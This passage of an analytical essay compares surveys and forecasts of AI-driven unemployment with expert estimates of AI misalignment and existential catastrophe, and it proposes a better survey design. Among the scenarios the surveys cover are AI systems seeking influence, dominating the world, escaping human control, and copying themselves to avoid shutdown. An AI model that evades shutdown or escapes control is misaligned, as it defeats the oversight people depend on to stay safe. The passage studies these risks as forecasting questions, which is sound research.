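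The December figures are still worse than present conditions. When the hub opened, long-term unemployment was about 1% and unemployment among new graduates was about 6%, according to Metaculus. Official projections at the time showed employment growing by about 3% over the decade. Forecasters now expect the number of software developers to fall by 10% by 2035 and the number of registered nurses to rise by 12%.

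In answer to a separate question, the forecasters expected employment in 2035 to be 0.7% higher than in 2025 if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. That is about three percentage points above their main forecast, so they are at least consistent in attributing the decline to AI, although fewer people answered this question.

The forecasters disagree about timing. Patrick Molgaard, one of the site's professional forecasters, argues that jobs can outlast the need for them. The number of people employed to process photographs took five years to halve after 2010, even though digital cameras had already made most of their work unnecessary by then.

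### Which catastrophes researchers feared in 2020

Surveys about AI catastrophe have mostly left out jobs. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

The three asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the one that had happened:

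- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems later fail catastrophically.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- AI makes a war between humans much worse.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

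The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". These probabilities are conditional on AI causing an existential catastrophe, so a researcher who put the chance of that at 10% and gave war 12.5% was estimating a 1.25% chance of a catastrophic AI war.

The first three scenarios involve misalignment, and the median researcher gave them 50% in total. That is more than the sum of the three scenarios' medians, which can differ from the median of the totals. For example, if three people each give 60% to a different scenario and nothing to the other two, every scenario has a median of zero, but everyone's total is 60%.

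None of the five scenarios was about people losing influence because nobody needed their work. A researcher who worried about that could have put it under "other", or interpreted the scenario about easily measured goals broadly enough to include it. The survey therefore doesn't show whether researchers would have rated job loss as low as war and misuse, or how it would have compared with the 50% for misalignment. A survey can only measure opinions about dangers its designers have thought of, and Kulveit and colleagues did not publish their paper on gradual disempowerment until 2025.

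The median researcher rated their confidence in their answers at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant a random answer. Each scenario got 70% or more from at least one researcher.

### A debate that changed few minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why they disagreed, in what it called an adversarial collaboration. The eleven sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the eleven "concerned" participants were AI risk experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community.

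The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and arguing. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

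The two groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics spread this risk over many centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

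Both groups, however, gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics evidently did not think that such AI would soon take control or kill everyone. Some argued that physical abilities would still matter, and that people would keep a "long tail" of tasks.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about catastrophe. AI's near-term economic effects did not seem to be a strong crux. A better one was whether evaluators would find AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

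The result suggests that a wave of layoffs by 2030 would not persuade many sceptics that loss of control was close. It does not show that job loss and catastrophe are statistically independent. If both groups expected the same economic effects, neither would learn much from seeing them, even if the two risks had a common cause.

### Newer surveys that divide the risk by cause

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 survey of 272 experts, comes closest to a direct comparison because it covers both unemployment and misalignment. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, both with no new precautions and with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and companies. With those efforts, the mean estimate was 11% for inequality and unemployment and 9% for misalignment. The misalignment estimate was about eight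 points higher with no new precautions.

Experts rated job loss as a slightly greater danger than misalignment, but the difference is too small to mean much, and the two ratings came from different groups of people. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 66 people rated inequality and unemployment and 125 rated misalignment, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

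The broad definition of "catastrophe" is a bigger problem. It included any event that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and it also included the worldwide collapse of democracy. American employers pay more than a hundred times $100 billion in wages each year, so a 1% fall in pay would cost workers more than that amount. A million deaths from a misaligned system would be far worse, but both would count as a catastrophe. Two experts who both answered 11% might therefore have imagined completely different events.

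The survey also divides the process by which people might lose power after losing their jobs among the categories of unemployment, "power centralization", "loss of human agency" and the devaluation of human effort. Misalignment similarly overlaps with a category for dangerous capabilities. Adding the categories together would count some futures several times, and choosing only one category for each risk would leave out much of the danger.

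The experts did broadly agree with Shah and colleagues about remedies for structural risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, concludes that guardrails on AI models may not be enough to deal with the replacement of human labour, and also suggests competition policy and labour protections.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines catastrophe more strictly, as AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In May and June 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave this a 5% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 1% and 2% if progress is slow.

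The panel also considered smaller disasters that killed at least 50 people or caused $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. The panel most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure to cause it, followed by military AI. Unemployment was not among the main causes the institute reports, which is unsurprising because a count of deaths is a poor measure of job loss.

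One of the panel's questions concerned political power. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies, and the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. The experts who gave the highest probabilities blamed better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Nobody asked the panel whether governments would also turn authoritarian because they no longer needed their citizens' work.

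### When forecasters expect AGI

Both risks depend on when very capable AI arrives. In April and May 2026, the same panel forecast when AGI would exist. AGI here meant AI that could outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

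The experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. They thought there was an 80% chance that it would ever arrive and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. They also gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 if it arrived at all, which makes about 20% overall.

Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts have proved inaccurate. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. During the survey, METR found that AI could complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate. If that length has since doubled every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports for leading models, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

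AGI in this sense might not immediately reduce the need for office workers, because the definition allowed AI to cost up to five times as much as the people it could replace. It might not lower wages until its price fell.

### Why the numbers don't compare

These forecasts differ in almost everything that matters for a comparison.

| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Assumption about AI or policy | Probability |
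|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Participation of 55% or less | 2050 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | About 50% |
| Forecasters on Metaculus | Employment at least 2.2% below its 2025 level | 2035 | None | 50% |
| Experts on inequality and employment | Catastrophe from inequality and unemployment | 2030 | Pragmatic precautions | 11% |
| Experts on misalignment | Catastrophe from misalignment | 2030 | Pragmatic precautions | 9% |
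| AI experts on the institute's panel | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% |
| Sceptics and concerned participants in 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | None | 0.12% and 20% |
| The same people | Severe harm, including extinction | About 3000 | None | 30% and 40% |

The outcome in the first row is five times as likely as the one in the fifth, but it need not mean harmful job loss. A country where 55% of adults take part in the labour force might be a pleasant one, with long retirements and generous pensions, whereas a world in which a tenth of humanity has died would be catastrophic.

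The panel's 10% applies only if AI progress is rapid. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, as the economists thought, and the risk is otherwise 2%, the overall risk is about 3%. The 14% comes from asking respondents which of three scenarios would fit the world best, so someone could pick the rapid scenario without expecting everything in it to come true.

Researchers also summarise the answers differently. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is almost 10%. The survey of 272 experts gives means, while the institute's panel gives medians, so the surveyed experts would look more worried even if both groups held identical views.

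Similar forecasts of the labour share can mislead if they use different measures. The economists expected a share of 54.3% in 2030, down about one point from 55.5% in 2025. Metaculus forecasters expect 55.7% in 2035, but on a measure that started at 62.1%, so they expect a fall of more than six points.

The fairest comparison available uses two of the institute's surveys, which both assume rapid progress by 2030 and include forecasts for 2050. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45% by 2050. The panel's AI experts gave a 5% chance that AI would have killed a tenth of humanity by then. So extreme job loss looks more likely than extreme loss of life, but this comparison doesn't show which risk is worse or whether both would happen in the same futures.

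### What a survey would have to ask

A better survey would begin with outcomes that are about equally bad, and define them by what happens to people. One might be that most adults in a country can no longer afford food and housing, and another that they can no longer change their government, whether or not it still holds elections. Respondents would then estimate how likely each outcome is by a fixed year, such as 2060, and how likely people would be to recover from it within twenty years.

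The next question would be how the outcome came about. Respondents could say whether AI systems had acted against the wishes of the people in charge of them, or had obeyed while those people stopped needing everyone else. Since both might happen, it would be a mistake to make respondents choose one cause. They could divide 100 points among four futures instead, and then do so again on the assumption that engineers had solved alignment. An invented respondent might answer like this:

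| By 2060 | Points | Points if alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disaster | 70 | 78 |
| People lose their livelihoods or political power while AI obeys its owners | 12 | 22 |
| AI escapes human control, without mass job loss first | 6 | 0 |
| Mass job loss, then AI escapes human control | 12 | 0 |

This person thinks the two risks are closely linked. They expect AI to escape control in half of the futures with mass job loss (12 of 24 points), but in only 8% of the others (6 of 76). Solving alignment would lower the total risk only from 30% to 22%, because it would prevent every escape but leave most of those who had lost their jobs as powerless as before. A respondent who shared Greenblatt's view of alignment would put fewer points in the second row of the last column, and one who feared obedient armies would put more.

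Researchers could also test remedies by having respondents repeat the exercise on the assumption that every citizen owned a share of the AI companies, or that hospitals and power companies had kept enough staff to run without AI. If assuming shared ownership led respondents to move points out of the second row but not the third or fourth, that would support treating the two risks as separate problems with separate budgets.

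Economists, AI safety researchers and superforecasters should all answer every question. Otherwise, an apparent difference between the risks could just be a difference between the professions. The survey should also include some questions whose answers will be known within a year or two, such as how many people will have jobs in 2028, so that researchers can check who forecasts well. In 2030 they will be able to do this for many of the forecasts from 2023 and 2026. Being right about employment in 2030 would be a reason to listen to a forecaster about human control in 2100, though they could still be wrong.
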